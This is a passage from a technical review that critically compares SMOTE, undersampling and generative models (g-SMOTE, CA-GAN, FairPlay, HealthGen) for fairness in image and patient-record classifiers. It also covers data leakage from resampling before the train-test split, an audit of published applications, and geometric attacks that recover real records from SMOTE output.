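This criticism mostly doesn't apply to the undersampling benchmarks, because they use worst-cell accuracy, which can't rise just because other cells get worse. Zietlow and colleagues recommend a measure of this kind. Worst-cell accuracy still doesn't reflect losses in other cells, such as the 44 new errors in the CelebA example.

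The paper's own remedy is g-SMOTE, a version of SMOTE for images. Averaging two photographs pixel by pixel gives a double exposure, so g-SMOTE first uses a GAN to convert each photograph into a list of numbers that describes it. It then chooses several near neighbours with the same label, draws a random point in the region between them, and uses the GAN to turn that point into a picture. The adaptive version repeatedly checks which group has the lowest accuracy on held-out images and adds pictures of that group. The table shows averages over 32 attributes, in percent or percentage points.

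| Groups and training images | Method | Accuracy | Lowest group accuracy | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sexes, 10,000 | Untreated | 89.4 | 85.7 | 23.2 |
| | g-SMOTE | 89.6 | 85.9 | 24.7 |
| | Adaptive g-SMOTE | 89.6 | 85.9 | 25.0 |
| Four cells, 160,000 | Untreated | 87.4 | 61.7 | 22.0 |
| | g-SMOTE | 87.3 | 61.8 | 21.9 |
| | Adaptive g-SMOTE | 85.8 | 68.1 | 12.3 |

With two groups, g-SMOTE raised the lowest accuracy by a quarter of a point but widened the gap in true positive rates, so it would have looked like a failure if only the gap had been reported. With four cells and all the images, ordinary g-SMOTE gained almost nothing, while the adaptive version gained more than six points. Choosing the right cell to enlarge evidently mattered more than generating new faces. The comparison did not include a run that adaptively repeated real photographs, which would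 show whether the artificial ones were needed.

### Later tests and medical images

Newer methods try to balance cells without a record of the misleading attribute. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) identifies likely rare cells by how examples cluster, then trains a new classifier on a balanced sample. Its worst-cell accuracy averaged 82.0 percent across the same four benchmarks, compared with 61.2 for ordinary training. Cell undersampling averaged 78.8 in the study by Idrissi and colleagues, but the two studies tuned their models differently, so the 3-point difference is not a reliable measure of progress.

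*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) flags suspect examples in Waterbirds and gives them more weight. Worst-cell accuracy rose from 57.3 to 80.8 percent, although the method flagged about twice as many examples as the rare cells contained. Accuracy in the common cells fell by one to two points. The result comes from a single run on one data set and is well below the 89.1 percent that undersampling reached when the cells were known.

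Balancing has been less successful in medical imaging when the groups are demographic. Alloula and colleagues found that balancing the training data of two radiology models by gender or race had little effect. They also cite studies by Weng and colleagues (2023) and Čevora and colleagues (2025) in which, in some cases, performance on images of women stayed constant or even fell as women's share of the training data grew. These results are consistent with those from CelebA, where sex was a strong misleading cue and balancing the cells removed it. If a radiology model does not rely on sex as a cue, changing the number of women in its training data does not fix the problem.

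Resampling by group can still be useful for testing. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) resamples the test images to represent demographic groups equally without changing disease prevalence. This makes the groups' ROC AUCs easier to compare and leaves the training data unchanged.

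## SMOTE and undersampling as baselines for generative models of patient records

Whether a generative model of patient records outperforms SMOTE or undersampling depends on what the researchers used each baseline to balance, how they formatted the records for it, and which score they compared. The two studies of hospital data that introduced the generators CA-GAN and FairPlay show how much these choices matter.

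### Artificial Black patients in intensive care

The CA-GAN study, *Generative AI mitigates representation bias and improves model fairness*, used two sets of intensive-care patients from the hospital database MIMIC-III. The first covers acute hypotension (dangerously low blood pressure) and has 395 Black and 2,948 White patients, with 20 variables for each of 48 hours. The second covers sepsis and has 461 Black and 3,731 White patients, with 44 variables at 15 time points four hours apart.

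Balancing the groups meant adding about 2,550 synthetic Black patients for hypotension. CA-GAN trains on all patients, with each patient's group as a label, so it can learn general patterns from White patients and then generate only Black patients. SMOTE and WGAN-GP*, the earlier GAN that CA-GAN extends, used only the Black patients' records.

Marchesi and colleagues first compared how closely the artificial records resembled real ones. For each variable, they calculated the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the variable has the same distribution in both sets and grows as the distributions diverge. They summarised each method by its median divergence across variables. The table gives those medians and separate medians for two kinds of hypotension variable, calculated here from the published values.

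| Variables | SMOTE | WGAN-GP* | CA-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotension, all 20 | 0.034 | 0.027 | 0.006 |
| Hypotension, 13 clinical measurements and treatments | 0.021 | 0.135 | 0.088 |
| Hypotension, 7 "was it measured?" flags | 0.058 | 0.003 | 0.0003 |
| Sepsis, all 44 | 0.02296 | 0.06105 | 0.02292 |

CA-GAN clearly beat SMOTE on hypotension because of the seven flags that record whether staff measured something in a given hour. On the 13 clinical variables, such as blood pressure and creatinine, SMOTE was closer to the real data on nine. On sepsis the two medians are practically equal, and SMOTE was closer on 25 of the 44 variables. On a second measure of the same kind, maximum mean discrepancy, CA-GAN also did better on hypotension and SMOTE did slightly better on sepsis.

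The flags matter because a doctor's decision to order a test gives information about the patient. But SMOTE's poor score on these yes-or-no variables may be due more to the lack of a suitable version for mixed data than to a weakness of interpolation in general. On correlations between variables, CA-GAN came closest to the real data for categorical variables, and SMOTE came closest for numerical ones.

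### What resemblance can show

Resemblance measured one variable at a time is weak evidence that artificial records are useful. Random copies of real Black patients' records would score close to zero on every variable and beat all three methods, but they would add nothing that weighting the original records could not.

Marchesi and colleagues checked for copying by measuring the distance from each artificial record to the real ones. The smallest distance for hypotension was 0.0023 with SMOTE, 52.6 with CA-GAN and 66.0 with WGAN-GP*. For sepsis, the smallest distances were 0.033, 44.2 and 47.9.

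SMOTE is bound to do poorly on this test because λ is random. The closest of 2,550 new records will typically lie only about 1/5,000 of the way along the line from one real patient to another, but the average record lies a quarter of the way from the nearer end. The minimum reflects a single record out of thousands, so a median would be more informative about copying.

A large distance from the real records isn't good in itself. WGAN-GP* had the largest distances on both data sets, but in the study's two-dimensional plots its records lay almost entirely apart from those of real patients. Random noise would be even further away. Whether someone could identify a patient from the artificial records is a separate question, which should be tested with simulated attacks.

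SMOTE passes some plausibility checks automatically. An appendix to the 2024 preprint of *Generative AI mitigates representation bias and improves model fairness* checks whether systolic blood pressure is higher than diastolic, as it should always be. This held for 99.94 percent of the real sepsis readings and 99.93 percent of CA-GAN's synthetic ones. If it holds for two patients, it also holds for every point on the line between them, so SMOTE with a single λ per record can't introduce this error.

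### How SMOTE sees a hospital stay

SMOTE needs each patient's data as one row of numbers, and the article does not explain how the researchers turned a 48-hour stay into such a row. The two obvious ways to do this both put SMOTE at a disadvantage.

If each row is a whole stay, the hypotension data have 48 × 20 = 960 columns and 395 Black patients. With more columns than records, interpolated values lose about a third of their variance, as Blagus and Lusa showed for gene data. The plots in the CA-GAN study show SMOTE's records covering less of the real range. Interpolation also blurs the timing of events. If one patient's blood pressure collapses at hour 10 and another's at hour 30, a record halfway between them has two half-sized drops, which neither patient had.

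If each row is instead a single hour, SMOTE has 18,960 rows with 20 columns, which suits it much better. But then nothing connects one artificial hour to the next, so the hours are plausible individually but don't form a plausible stay.

An analyst training a classifier to predict one outcome per patient could avoid both problems by first summarising each stay, for example by the lowest, highest and latest value of each variable. SMOTE would then work on a few dozen columns. A generator that produces whole stays has an advantage when someone needs the sequence itself, to train a forecasting model or to share data, but predicting one outcome often doesn't require the sequence.

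### The fairness test had no SMOTE arm

For their main fairness result, Marchesi and colleagues trained a random forest to predict whether a sepsis patient's last lactate reading would exceed a clinical threshold. They trained it first on the real data and then on the real data plus CA-GAN's synthetic Black patients. They tested both versions on real patients whose records had not been used to train the generator.

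| Training data | ROC AUC, Black patients | ROC AUC, White patients | Gap | ROC AUC, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real patients only | 0.569 | 0.652 | 0.083 | 0.611 |
| With CA-GAN's records | 0.620 | 0.643 | 0.025 | 0.629 |

Most of the narrowing came from better predictions for Black patients, whose score rose by 0.051, while the score for White patients fell by 0.009. A shift in predicted probabilities can't explain a gain in ROC AUC.

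But the comparison is only with a classifier trained without rebalancing. The published results include no classifier trained on SMOTE's records, on duplicated records of Black patients or on an undersampled set of White patients' records. CA-GAN's records resembled the real ones more closely than SMOTE's did for hypotension, and the two methods nearly tied for sepsis, but the article gives no evidence on which leads to fairer predictions.

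The gain is also uncertain. If the test set included a fifth of the 461 Black patients and half of those had high lactate, the ROC AUC would have a standard error of about 0.06 from patient sampling alone. Comparing two models on the same patients removes some of that noise. The reported p-value of 0.024 appears to reflect repeated runs on one fixed test set, so it would not show whether the gain holds for other patients.

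The preprint reported the same test with a neural network for sequences. The score for Black patients rose from 0.65 to 0.69, and the score for White patients stayed at 0.70. The change was in the same direction as with the random forest, which is encouraging. But even without artificial patients, the network scored higher for Black patients (0.65) than the random forest did after augmentation (0.62). A better classifier may therefore have helped as much as the artificial patients, although the test procedures differed.

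### Removing 80 percent of the women

In another experiment, Marchesi and colleagues removed 80 percent of the data from women with sepsis, trained CA-GAN on what was left, and then trained a network to forecast each patient's next measurements. The table shows the median forecasting error for women across 34 variables.

| Training data for the forecasting network | Median absolute error |
|---|---|
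| Real data with 80 percent of the women's records missing | 4.78 |
| Complete real data | 3.29 |
| CA-GAN's records only | 3.19 |
| Real and CA-GAN's records together | 2.87 |

Too little training probably explains why the artificial records of women appeared better than the real ones they replaced. With the reduced data, the network's average error for blood sodium was 32.7, compared with 3.7 for the complete data. Sodium normally lies between about 135 and 145 millimoles per litre, so guessing 140 every time would usually be off by only a few units. The network had evidently not learned even the typical value.

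If each network made the same number of passes through its data, a smaller data set also meant fewer updates. Artificial records would then help simply by prolonging training, and copies of the remaining women's records would do the same. The study did not test duplication or SMOTE here. The same symptom appears in the test on Black sepsis patients, where the sodium error was 29.0 with real data alone and 3.7 with CA-GAN's records added.

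A median across variables with different units can also hide worse results for some of them. On the hypotension data, the median error for Black patients fell from 8.49 to 6.84 when CA-GAN's records were added to the real ones. But the error rose for six of the 13 variables, and it almost tripled for the Glasgow Coma Score, a measure of consciousness.

### FairPlay and its headline scores

Theodorou, Danek and colleagues (2025), in *Improving medical machine learning models with generative balancing for equity and excellence*, trained classifiers on records generated by SMOTE. Their own method, FairPlay, uses a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to generate a patient's history as a sequence of medical codes. The sequence begins with the outcome and the patient's group, so the researchers can specify a woman who died, and the network generates the rest of her history.

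They predicted death in hospital using two databases, with 164,864 patient records from many US intensive-care units in eICU and 190,252 from one Boston hospital in MIMIC-IV. Every input was a yes or no, such as whether the patient had a certain diagnosis or whether a lab value fell in a certain tenth of its range. This gave 1,301 inputs for eICU and 9,671 for MIMIC-IV.

The table shows the mean F1 of five classifiers and the individual F1 scores of two of them. MCRAGE generates records with a diffusion model, and SMA is the tree-based generator of Juwara and colleagues.

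| Training data | eICU, mean | eICU, random forest | eICU, XGBoost | MIMIC-IV, mean | MIMIC-IV, random forest | MIMIC-IV, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.376 | 0.272 | 0.490 | 0.296 | 0.150 | 0.400 |
| Duplication | 0.381 | 0.240 | 0.504 | 0.130 | 0.011 | 0.155 |
| Undersampling | 0.442 | 0.487 | 0.486 | 0.109 | 0.016 | 0.161 |
| SMOTE | 0.427 | 0.440 | 0.500 | 0.252 | 0.124 | 0.393 |
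| MCRAGE | 0.376 | 0.295 | 0.491 | 0.298 | 0.172 | 0.399 |
| SMA | 0.280 | 0.091 | 0.369 | | | |
| FairPlay | 0.457 | 0.487 | 0.513 | 0.329 | 0.266 | 0.407 |

In this comparison, the methods balanced only the outcome. FairPlay generated synthetic patients who died, roughly nine for every real death in eICU, without regard to age, sex or race. The headline improvement of 21 percent, from 0.376 to 0.457, therefore concerns a rare outcome, not demographic groups.

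The gain also varies widely across classifiers. In eICU, the random forest and the nearest-neighbour classifier, which had the lowest untreated scores, account for about four-fifths of the rise in the mean. In MIMIC-IV, the random forest alone accounts for 70 percent of it. XGBoost gained 0.023 in eICU and 0.007 in MIMIC-IV. Undersampling, which deletes records, gave the random forest in eICU the same score as FairPlay, 0.487.

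### What F1 hides when nobody tunes the threshold

Theodorou and colleagues found that FairPlay did not improve ROC AUC, "merely maintaining" it. They present the rise in F1 without threshold tuning as a benefit, because a hospital can leave the rest of its software unchanged. But if a method raises F1 while ranking patients only about as well as before, most of the rise probably comes from flagging more patients.

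F1 is twice the number of deaths flagged, divided by the number of patients flagged plus the number of deaths. Suppose 80 of 1,000 patients die. At the default threshold of 0.5, a model flags 20 patients, 14 of whom die, and its F1 is 28/100 = 0.28. At a threshold of 0.2, the same model flags 100 patients, 44 of whom die, and its F1 is 88/180 = 0.49. Changing only the threshold in this invented example gives almost the same two scores as the untreated and FairPlay-trained random forests in eICU.

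The formula also gives the best threshold for a calibrated model. Flagging one more patient with risk p adds 2p to the numerator, on average, and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 whenever 2p is greater than the current F1. F1 is therefore highest when the model flags everyone whose risk is above half the best achievable F1. If the best F1 is about 0.5, the best threshold is about 0.25.

The untreated models used the default threshold of 0.5, which is too high, but full balancing can make the effective threshold too low. Only about 7 percent of eICU stays ended in death, so if a model fully learns the balanced class proportions, a threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a true risk of about 7 percent. A method that shifts the predictions only part of the way will have an effective threshold nearer to 25 percent and score a higher F1, even if it ranks patients no better.

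SMOTE often shifts the predicted probabilities of tree models only part of the way, as the clinical calibration results showed. FairPlay's records might do the same, because a classifier can partly tell them from real ones. The published F1 scores can't show whether a method predicts better or its partial shift happens to suit the classification threshold. Choosing a threshold for each method on validation data would distinguish the two, as would comparing calibration.

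### The collapse on MIMIC-IV

Undersampling and duplication did much worse than no treatment on MIMIC-IV, which is a large part of why simple methods seem to fail on complex records. Theodorou and colleagues suggest that undersampling leaves the models too few records to learn from. That can't be the whole reason, because duplication also did badly and it removes no patients. MIMIC-IV also has about 29,500 patients who died, so a balanced training set would hold about 47,000 patients, twice as many as in eICU, where undersampling did well.

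The scores themselves are strangely low. Each classifier made a prediction for every hospital visit, and roughly 7 percent of visits in MIMIC-IV ended in death, so flagging every visit would give an F1 of about 0.13. The undersampled models averaged 0.109. The random forest scored 0.016, so either its precision or its recall was below 2 percent. Undersampling normally raises recall, but a precision below 2 percent would mean that the flagged patients died less often than average.

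The large number of inputs may partly explain the low scores, since rare codes give a model many chances to overfit. But scores this far below those of a trivial rule suggest that the balanced training data didn't match the test data, and they shouldn't count as a general finding about undersampling.

SMOTE had a different problem if the researchers used the standard version, because interpolation would have left fractions in the yes-or-no columns. All of SMOTE's new records were deaths, so a classifier could learn to predict death whenever it saw a fraction, a rule that always holds in training but never applies to a real patient. Chawla and colleagues proposed a version for purely categorical data in 2002, but the FairPlay study does not mention using it.

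The results fit this explanation fairly well. On MIMIC-IV, SMOTE cut the neural network's F1 from 0.428 to 0.210, while XGBoost hardly changed.

### Fairness scores for age, sex, race and insurance

In a second set of experiments, FairPlay balanced the cells. Theodorou and colleagues split eICU by age and by sex, and MIMIC-IV by race and by type of insurance. They measured fairness by dividing the minority groups' F1 by the majority group's, so 1 means equal F1.

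| Training data | eICU, age | eICU, sex | MIMIC-IV, race | MIMIC-IV, insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.772 | 0.971 | 1.217 | 0.907 |
| Undersampling | 0.961 | 0.992 | 1.203 | 0.922 |
| SMOTE | 0.912 | 0.978 | 1.108 | 1.008 |
| FairPlay | 1.038 | 0.991 | 1.197 | 0.923 |

Undersampling and FairPlay have nearly the same values in all four columns, and SMOTE came closest to 1 on race and insurance. The study's second fairness measure was the Theil index, which is zero when every group has the same F1. In eICU, undersampling had the lowest Theil index for both age and sex.

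As the article emphasises, only FairPlay improved both measures in all four experiments, but undersampling improved seven of the eight figures and fell 0.0006 short of improving the eighth, the Theil index for race.

Equal F1 is a doubtful target because F1 depends on the base rate. In the original MIMIC-IV data, F1 was higher for patients from racial minorities than for White patients, so moving the ratio towards 1 means shrinking the minority patients' advantage. Some groups, such as children and patients with unknown sex in eICU, were so small that the researchers warn of very large error margins.

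On MIMIC-IV, FairPlay raised F1 in every group, while undersampling achieved its fairness scores with much worse predictions for everyone, which is levelling down. On eICU, however, undersampling also had a good average F1 in the experiment on outcomes alone, so the case for using FairPlay instead is much weaker there.

### Diffusion models, language models and other generators

MCRAGE, a diffusion model, left the mean F1 unchanged on eICU, at 0.376, and almost unchanged on MIMIC-IV. This is weak evidence against using diffusion models for patient records. Theodorou and colleagues point out that MCRAGE and SMA were developed and tested on data with few columns, most of them not binary, and that their poor results reflect the change of setting. The same defence applies to SMOTE, which is even less suited to data with 9,671 binary columns.

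When a cell is very rare, SMA's synthetic copy of the data contains so few suitable patients that SMA has to repeat them many times, which makes it a weaker version of duplication. SMA was also too slow to run on MIMIC-IV.

Bing, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional generation of medical time series for extrapolation to underrepresented populations*, introduced HealthGen, which generates both the measurements in a time series and the pattern of missing values. They used data from 34,472 patients in MIMIC-III to predict five treatments, such as mechanical ventilation. For ventilation, a classifier trained only on HealthGen's records reached a ROC AUC of 0.769, compared with 0.809 for one trained on real data and at most 0.639 for those trained on data from three other generators. Real data gave better results than any generator's data for all five treatments.

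For the fairness test, HealthGen added patients from the small insurance groups until all groups were equal in size. The rival generators could not produce patients from a chosen group, so they added the same number of patients without targeting. HealthGen's improvement for patients with government insurance therefore combines the effects of better records and better targeting. SMOTE and duplication can both easily target a group, but Bing and colleagues included neither.

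Bing and colleagues also looked for cases in which a small group did much worse than the others and tested augmentation there. In one, the classifier's ROC AUC for government-insured patients was below 0.5, worse than guessing, with very few positive cases. A score that low is probably partly bad luck, and retraining on almost any altered data might have raised it. Bing and colleagues say that the benefit does not hold in general, and they found it only where the gap between groups was large and the classifier worked reasonably well for the other groups.

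The most useful control comes from *An Evaluation of Pretrained Generative Models for Augmenting Small Health Data* (El Emam, 2026), which did not examine demographic groups. El Emam drew 50 or 350 records from each of 13 health data sets and enlarged these samples with seven generators, including a GAN, sequential trees and three language models. With TabPFN, the best classifier in the study, resampling the real records with replacement did about as well as any generator. El Emam concludes that the gains came mainly from the larger number of records.

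His finding is more credible because it went against his commercial interest, as one of the generators was a product of the company that had bought his own company. The 350 records are close in number to the 395 Black patients in the hypotension data, so the same control would have been informative there.

Language models could in principle do better for small groups because they bring medical knowledge from outside the data set. *LLM-Based Synthetic Tabular Data Generation for Health Equity*, a conference poster, describes using GPT-4 to write records of patients from smaller groups. It reports that these records can improve predictions for those groups, even compared with other augmentation and reweighting methods, though this leaves open how often they do. Unlike SMOTE, a language model may also add stereotypes about how a disease looks in a group, which the classifier then learns as if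 they were real data.

SMOTE is a weaker baseline for medical images because, in its plain form, it overlays one image on another. Ktena and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, used diffusion models to create pathology, chest X-ray and skin images of under-represented groups and conditions. Training on real and artificial images together improved diagnosis in those groups, especially on images unlike the training data. The natural simple baseline for images is to repeat real ones from the same groups and conditions.

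### How a weak baseline flatters a generator

The table lists the handicaps in these comparisons and a way to remove each one.

| Handicap | Where it occurs | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No simple method in the prediction test | CA-GAN, HealthGen | Train the same classifier on duplicated records, undersampled data and SMOTE's records |
| Unequal targets | HealthGen's rivals | Have every method add the same number of records to the same groups |
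| Unsuitable form of the data | SMOTE on yes-or-no columns, and probably on time series | Use the categorical version, or summarise each stay first |
| Threshold fixed at its default | FairPlay | Tune it for every method, and report ROC AUC and calibration |
| Average over strong and weak classifiers | FairPlay | Compare each method's best classifier |
| Tuning for one side only | CA-GAN | Tune the amount of resampling too |

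Tuning is easy to overlook because it seldom appears in the results. Marchesi and colleagues tripled the number of recurrent layers in the earlier GAN and lowered its learning rate and batch size. Developers make such changes until the method works on their data. SMOTE also has settings to tune, such as the number of neighbours and the amount of resampling. Burnaev and colleagues found that the best amount often does not make the classes equal in size.

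Scores averaged over classifiers can mislead, because a hospital would use only the best one. In eICU, that was XGBoost, which scored 0.490 without rebalancing, 0.504 with duplication and 0.513 with FairPlay. MCRAGE also reached 0.513, with a neural network. In MIMIC-IV, the best classifier was the neural network, which scored 0.428 without rebalancing and 0.442 with FairPlay. FairPlay's advantage over no rebalancing is therefore 0.023 in eICU and 0.014 in MIMIC-IV. Its advantage over duplication in eICU is 0.009, about the size of the standard errors.

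FairPlay was nevertheless the only method that raised F1 for all five classifiers on both databases, so it is less risky than SMOTE or undersampling for an analyst who can't choose the classifier or the threshold. Even if much of the gain comes from a moved threshold, FairPlay moved it without ruining the predictions on 9,671 inputs.

The objection about thresholds also doesn't apply to CA-GAN's improvement for Black patients, because it is a gain in ranking. The improvement appeared with two classifiers, but its source remains unknown. Theodorou and colleagues cite earlier work showing that generative models can't improve both ROC AUC and fairness unless they bring extra data or the classifier is weak. A random forest with a ROC AUC of 0.61 may well count as weak, so duplicating the 461 Black sepsis patients might help it just as much as CA-GAN did. Testing this would take minutes on the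 data the CA-GAN researchers already had.

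## How published studies apply and report resampling

Most researchers who use SMOTE apply it to a problem such as predicting strokes or loan defaults, rather than testing the method itself. Many of the scores they publish for their models are inflated because they resampled the data too early, and the same mistake could make a gap between demographic groups seem to close.

### An audit of 300 applications

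Intharah and colleagues searched three databases in November 2026 and identified 14,738 papers that apply an existing resampling method to a practical problem. They drew 300 at random, 100 from each of three periods, and found that 289 were genuine applications. Medicine was the largest field, with 106 papers. In 137 papers, the model was meant to inform a decision about a person, such as a patient or a borrower. They do not report how many of the papers resampled a demographic group instead of an outcome.

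They also tried to read 150 of the papers in full and obtained 116, of which 110 were applications.

| Practice | Papers out of 110 |
|---|---|
| Resampled only the training data | 41 |
| Resampled the whole data set before splitting it | 46 |
| Did not say which | 23 |
| Calculated results on resampled test data | 46 |
| Included the same model trained without resampling | 55 |
| Included class weights or a tuned threshold | 9 |
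| Assessed calibration | 2 |
| Reported accuracy | 92 |
| Reported ROC AUC | 48 |
| Tested the model on data from another source | 6 |
| Evaluated the model prospectively or in deployment | 0 |

The two counts of 46 match by coincidence. In the sample, 42 percent of papers resampled before splitting. Papers from 2024 or later made this mistake less often (13 of 39), and they account for three-quarters of all applications. After weighting for publication date, Intharah and colleagues estimate the share at 37 percent (95 percent interval, 26 to 48). Some of the 23 papers that don't describe the order of these steps probably made the mistake too.

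Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did most of the reading. Sessions of the model coded each paper under written rules, and separate sessions coded all the papers again without seeing the first results. The two codings agreed on 96 percent of the entries about safeguards in the full texts. Agreement was lowest on the type of validation a study used. Another AI session settled the differences, and the human researchers then checked 86 of the settled codes, including every change that could alter a count, and found no errors. Agreement between sessions of one model shows consistency more than accuracy, so the human check is stronger evidence of accuracy.

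Evaluations of new resampling methods are often flawed. Intharah and colleagues examined 71 experimental studies, nearly all of which introduced a method. Only 34 made clear that resampling was limited to the training data. In 35, the researchers used results on the evaluation data to choose their own method's settings or the amount of resampling. One study tried 294 configurations of its method and two of SMOTE. One study included class weights as a comparison, and three included an adjusted decision threshold. Of the 69 studies that proposed a method, 68 reported that it was the best overall.

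### How leakage inflates a score

Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, traced a series of near-perfect results to oversampling before the split. The studies used a public set of 300 recordings of electrical activity in the uterus, one per pregnancy, to predict preterm birth. Only 38 of the pregnancies ended early. Suppose an analyst balances these data with SMOTE and then tests a model by ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the records into ten parts and tests on each part in turn:

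1. SMOTE adds 224 artificial preterm records, each on a line between two of the 38 real ones.
2. Each real preterm record is therefore the seed of about six artificial records and the partner in about six more.
3. When a real preterm record lands in the test part, about 11 of its 12 artificial relatives land in the training data, all labelled "preterm".
4. A flexible model learns that this small region means "preterm" and labels the test record correctly, even if the measurements have nothing to do with preterm birth.
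5. About 85 percent of the preterm records in the test part are themselves artificial, and most of them also have close relatives in the training data.

A new patient has no relatives in the training data, so the model does much worse in a clinic.

Vandewiele and colleagues used pure noise to show that applying SMOTE before splitting the data inflates the measured performance. They generated 10,000 random points with five columns and labelled 10 percent of them positive at random, so no model could do better than guessing. The ROC AUC was 0.95 with SMOTE before the split, 0.48 with SMOTE after the split, and 0.49 without SMOTE.

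Vandewiele and colleagues found 24 machine-learning studies of the preterm data, 11 of which appeared to have oversampled before splitting the data into training and test sets. Intharah and colleagues put the number of studies with this flaw at more than 20. Vandewiele and colleagues rebuilt all 11, filling in missing details as favourably as they could. The table shows the six that reported ROC AUC for the whole data set.

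| Classifier and oversampling method | Published | Rebuilt, oversampling before the split | Rebuilt, oversampling after the split | No oversampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, SMOTE | 0.920 | 0.966 | 0.608 | 0.495 |
| AdaBoost, SMOTE | 0.986 | 0.961 | 0.574 | 0.464 |
| Random forest, SMOTE | 0.940 | 0.964 | 0.470 | 0.438 |
| Neural network, SMOTE | 0.940 | 0.956 | 0.507 | 0.491 |
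| Support vector machine, ADASYN | 0.990 | 0.991 | 0.543 | 0.508 |
| Quadratic discriminant analysis, ADASYN | 0.994 | 0.993 | 0.624 | 0.575 |

The rebuilt models came close to the published scores only when the data were oversampled before being split into training and test sets. Oversampling only the training data, which is the correct procedure, still raised ROC AUC in all 11 studies, by 1.6 to 11 points. But many of the models scored below 0.5 without oversampling, which is worse than guessing, and there were only 38 positive cases, so some of the improvement may be noise.

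*Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) offers a faster way to detect such flaws than rebuilding 11 studies. It uses only the published numbers and checks whether the stated experiment could have produced them. For example, if a model classifies each of the 300 pregnancies once, its recall over the 38 preterm births can be 37/38 (0.974) or 1, but nothing in between. A reported recall of 0.99 would mean that the test data were not what the paper described.

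### Test data that no longer resemble the patients

Resampling the test data distorts scores even without data leakage. Suppose a model flags 70 percent of sick patients and 8 percent of healthy ones, and 5 percent of patients are sick. Among 1,000 patients, it flags 35 of the 50 sick and 76 of the 950 healthy, so its precision is 32 percent and its F1 is 0.43. On a test set balanced to 500 sick and 500 healthy patients, the same model flags 350 and 40, so its precision rises to 90 percent and its F1 to 0.79.

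A balanced test set can also hide differences between groups. The model in the earlier example had identical error rates for men and women, but its F1 was 0.70 for men and 0.57 for women because fewer women had the outcome. If the analyst resamples the test data so that half of each sex has the outcome, F1 becomes 0.81 for both. The model and the patients have not changed, so a doctor would still see many more false alarms per true case among women.

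### Oversampling only the small group before the split

The preterm-birth studies balanced an outcome. What follows for demographic groups is an inference from how oversampling works, not a measured result.

Suppose a fair test would show that a model for the hospital with 9,000 men and 1,000 women catches 75 percent of heart disease in men and 50 percent in women. The analyst copies each woman's record until she has nine, for 9,000 in all, then sets aside a random fifth of all the records for testing. The chance that the other eight copies of a woman's test record are all in the test set too is 0.2⁸, or about 3 in a million. Nearly every woman in the test set is therefore also in the training data, while no man is in both.

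A flexible model can now recognize women from its training data. If it recognizes half of the sick women in the test set and detects half of the others from their symptoms, its recall for women is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, the same as for men. The gap seems to have closed, but the model would still miss half of the sick women who arrive next month.

With SMOTE, the leaked records in training are near-copies rather than exact copies, and about 1,600 of the 1,800 women in the test set are artificial, while all the men are real. The effect on recall depends on how SMOTE assigns the diagnosis. If it uses a majority vote that labels most artificial women healthy, the model learns little about sick women from the leaked records. Cell balancing leaks the most because it makes 143 artificial records for each sick woman and only three for each sick man. It inflates the score most for the smallest cell,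 which is usually the one whose score the analyst is trying to raise.

Random undersampling makes no copies, so it can't leak in this way. Resampling before the split therefore gives SMOTE and generative models an advantage over undersampling that is unrelated to the quality of the records they generate.

The closest test is the German Credit experiment by Ronval and colleagues. With SMOTE, the odds gap between men and women looked wider when some of the test records were artificial. The difference was within the noise, but it suggests that this kind of leakage may not always narrow a gap. Leakage could also make the smaller group look better served than the larger one.

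Fairness research has had related lapses. *FairPrep* (2019) describes a benchmarking framework for fairness methods that tuned each method on the test set. It also describes other studies that filled in missing values before splitting the data.

### The search for harm to fairness

Intharah and colleagues also searched PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for studies that measured harm from oversampling. AI sessions screened 429 records by title and abstract, one session per record, and accepted 27 studies. Fourteen of these measured calibration, with the mostly unfavourable results described earlier. All eight that measured leakage found inflated scores.

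The other five, all in health care, compared disparities between groups. Four reported smaller disparities after oversampling, and one had mixed results. Intharah and colleagues nevertheless call the question unsettled, and note that calibration errors could widen disparities if the errors differ between groups. Cell balancing would cause such a difference in the hospital example, because it inflates women's predicted risks more than men's.

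These five studies are evidence against the claim that oversampling usually widens disparities in health care, but they can't show that it is safe. Even if five randomly chosen studies found no clear harm, up to 45 percent of all such studies could still find it, and these five were not chosen at random. The survey also reports only counts, not the size of the changes or the measures used, so levelling down or a shift in predictions relative to a fixed threshold could explain some of the reductions in disparity.

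A PubMed search also misses most of the computer science literature, which includes less favourable results. For example, Panagiotou and colleagues found that using SMOTE-NC to add synthetic records of women to the Adult census data widened the odds gap.

### Recovering real people from artificial records

Releasing records generated by SMOTE can compromise the privacy of people in the original data. Ganev and colleagues designed two attacks that need only the released data and the knowledge that SMOTE produced them. Both work because every artificial record lies on a straight line between two real ones.

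One attack picks out the real records in augmented data, which mixes real and artificial records. When three records lie on one line, the middle one is almost certainly artificial, because three real records with many decimal places almost never line up. Removing every such middle record leaves the real ones. In tests on eight data sets, this separated real from artificial records almost perfectly.

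The other attack uses only the artificial records. It finds lines that contain at least three records and marks the points where at least three of these lines meet. Each artificial record lies on only one line, so these meeting points are real records. Every record that the attack reconstructed was real. The share of real records it recovered depends on the number of artificial records on each line, which is (r − 1)/k on average for a class ratio r and k neighbours.

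In the hospital example, increasing the number of women's records from 1,000 to 9,000 with five neighbours gives a ratio of 9 and an average of 1.6 artificial records per line, so many lines have too few records to be detected. On the two data sets with ratios close to 9, the attack recovered 43 and 62 percent of the real records. Increasing the number of sick women's records from 50 to 7,200 gives a ratio of 144 and an average of nearly 29 artificial records per line. The attack recovered every real record in all four data sets with ratios of 26 or more.

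Ganev and colleagues tested the attacks on outcome labels rather than demographic groups, but the attacks use only geometry, so they should work whatever the label means. They expose more of a group's members when the group is smaller. On two data sets with both categorical and numeric columns, the attacks ignored the categorical columns and still worked very well. SMOTE variants that place records inside a region instead of on a line would probably defeat these attacks, and rounding ages to whole years should make the lines harder to find. Other kinds of attack might still succeed.

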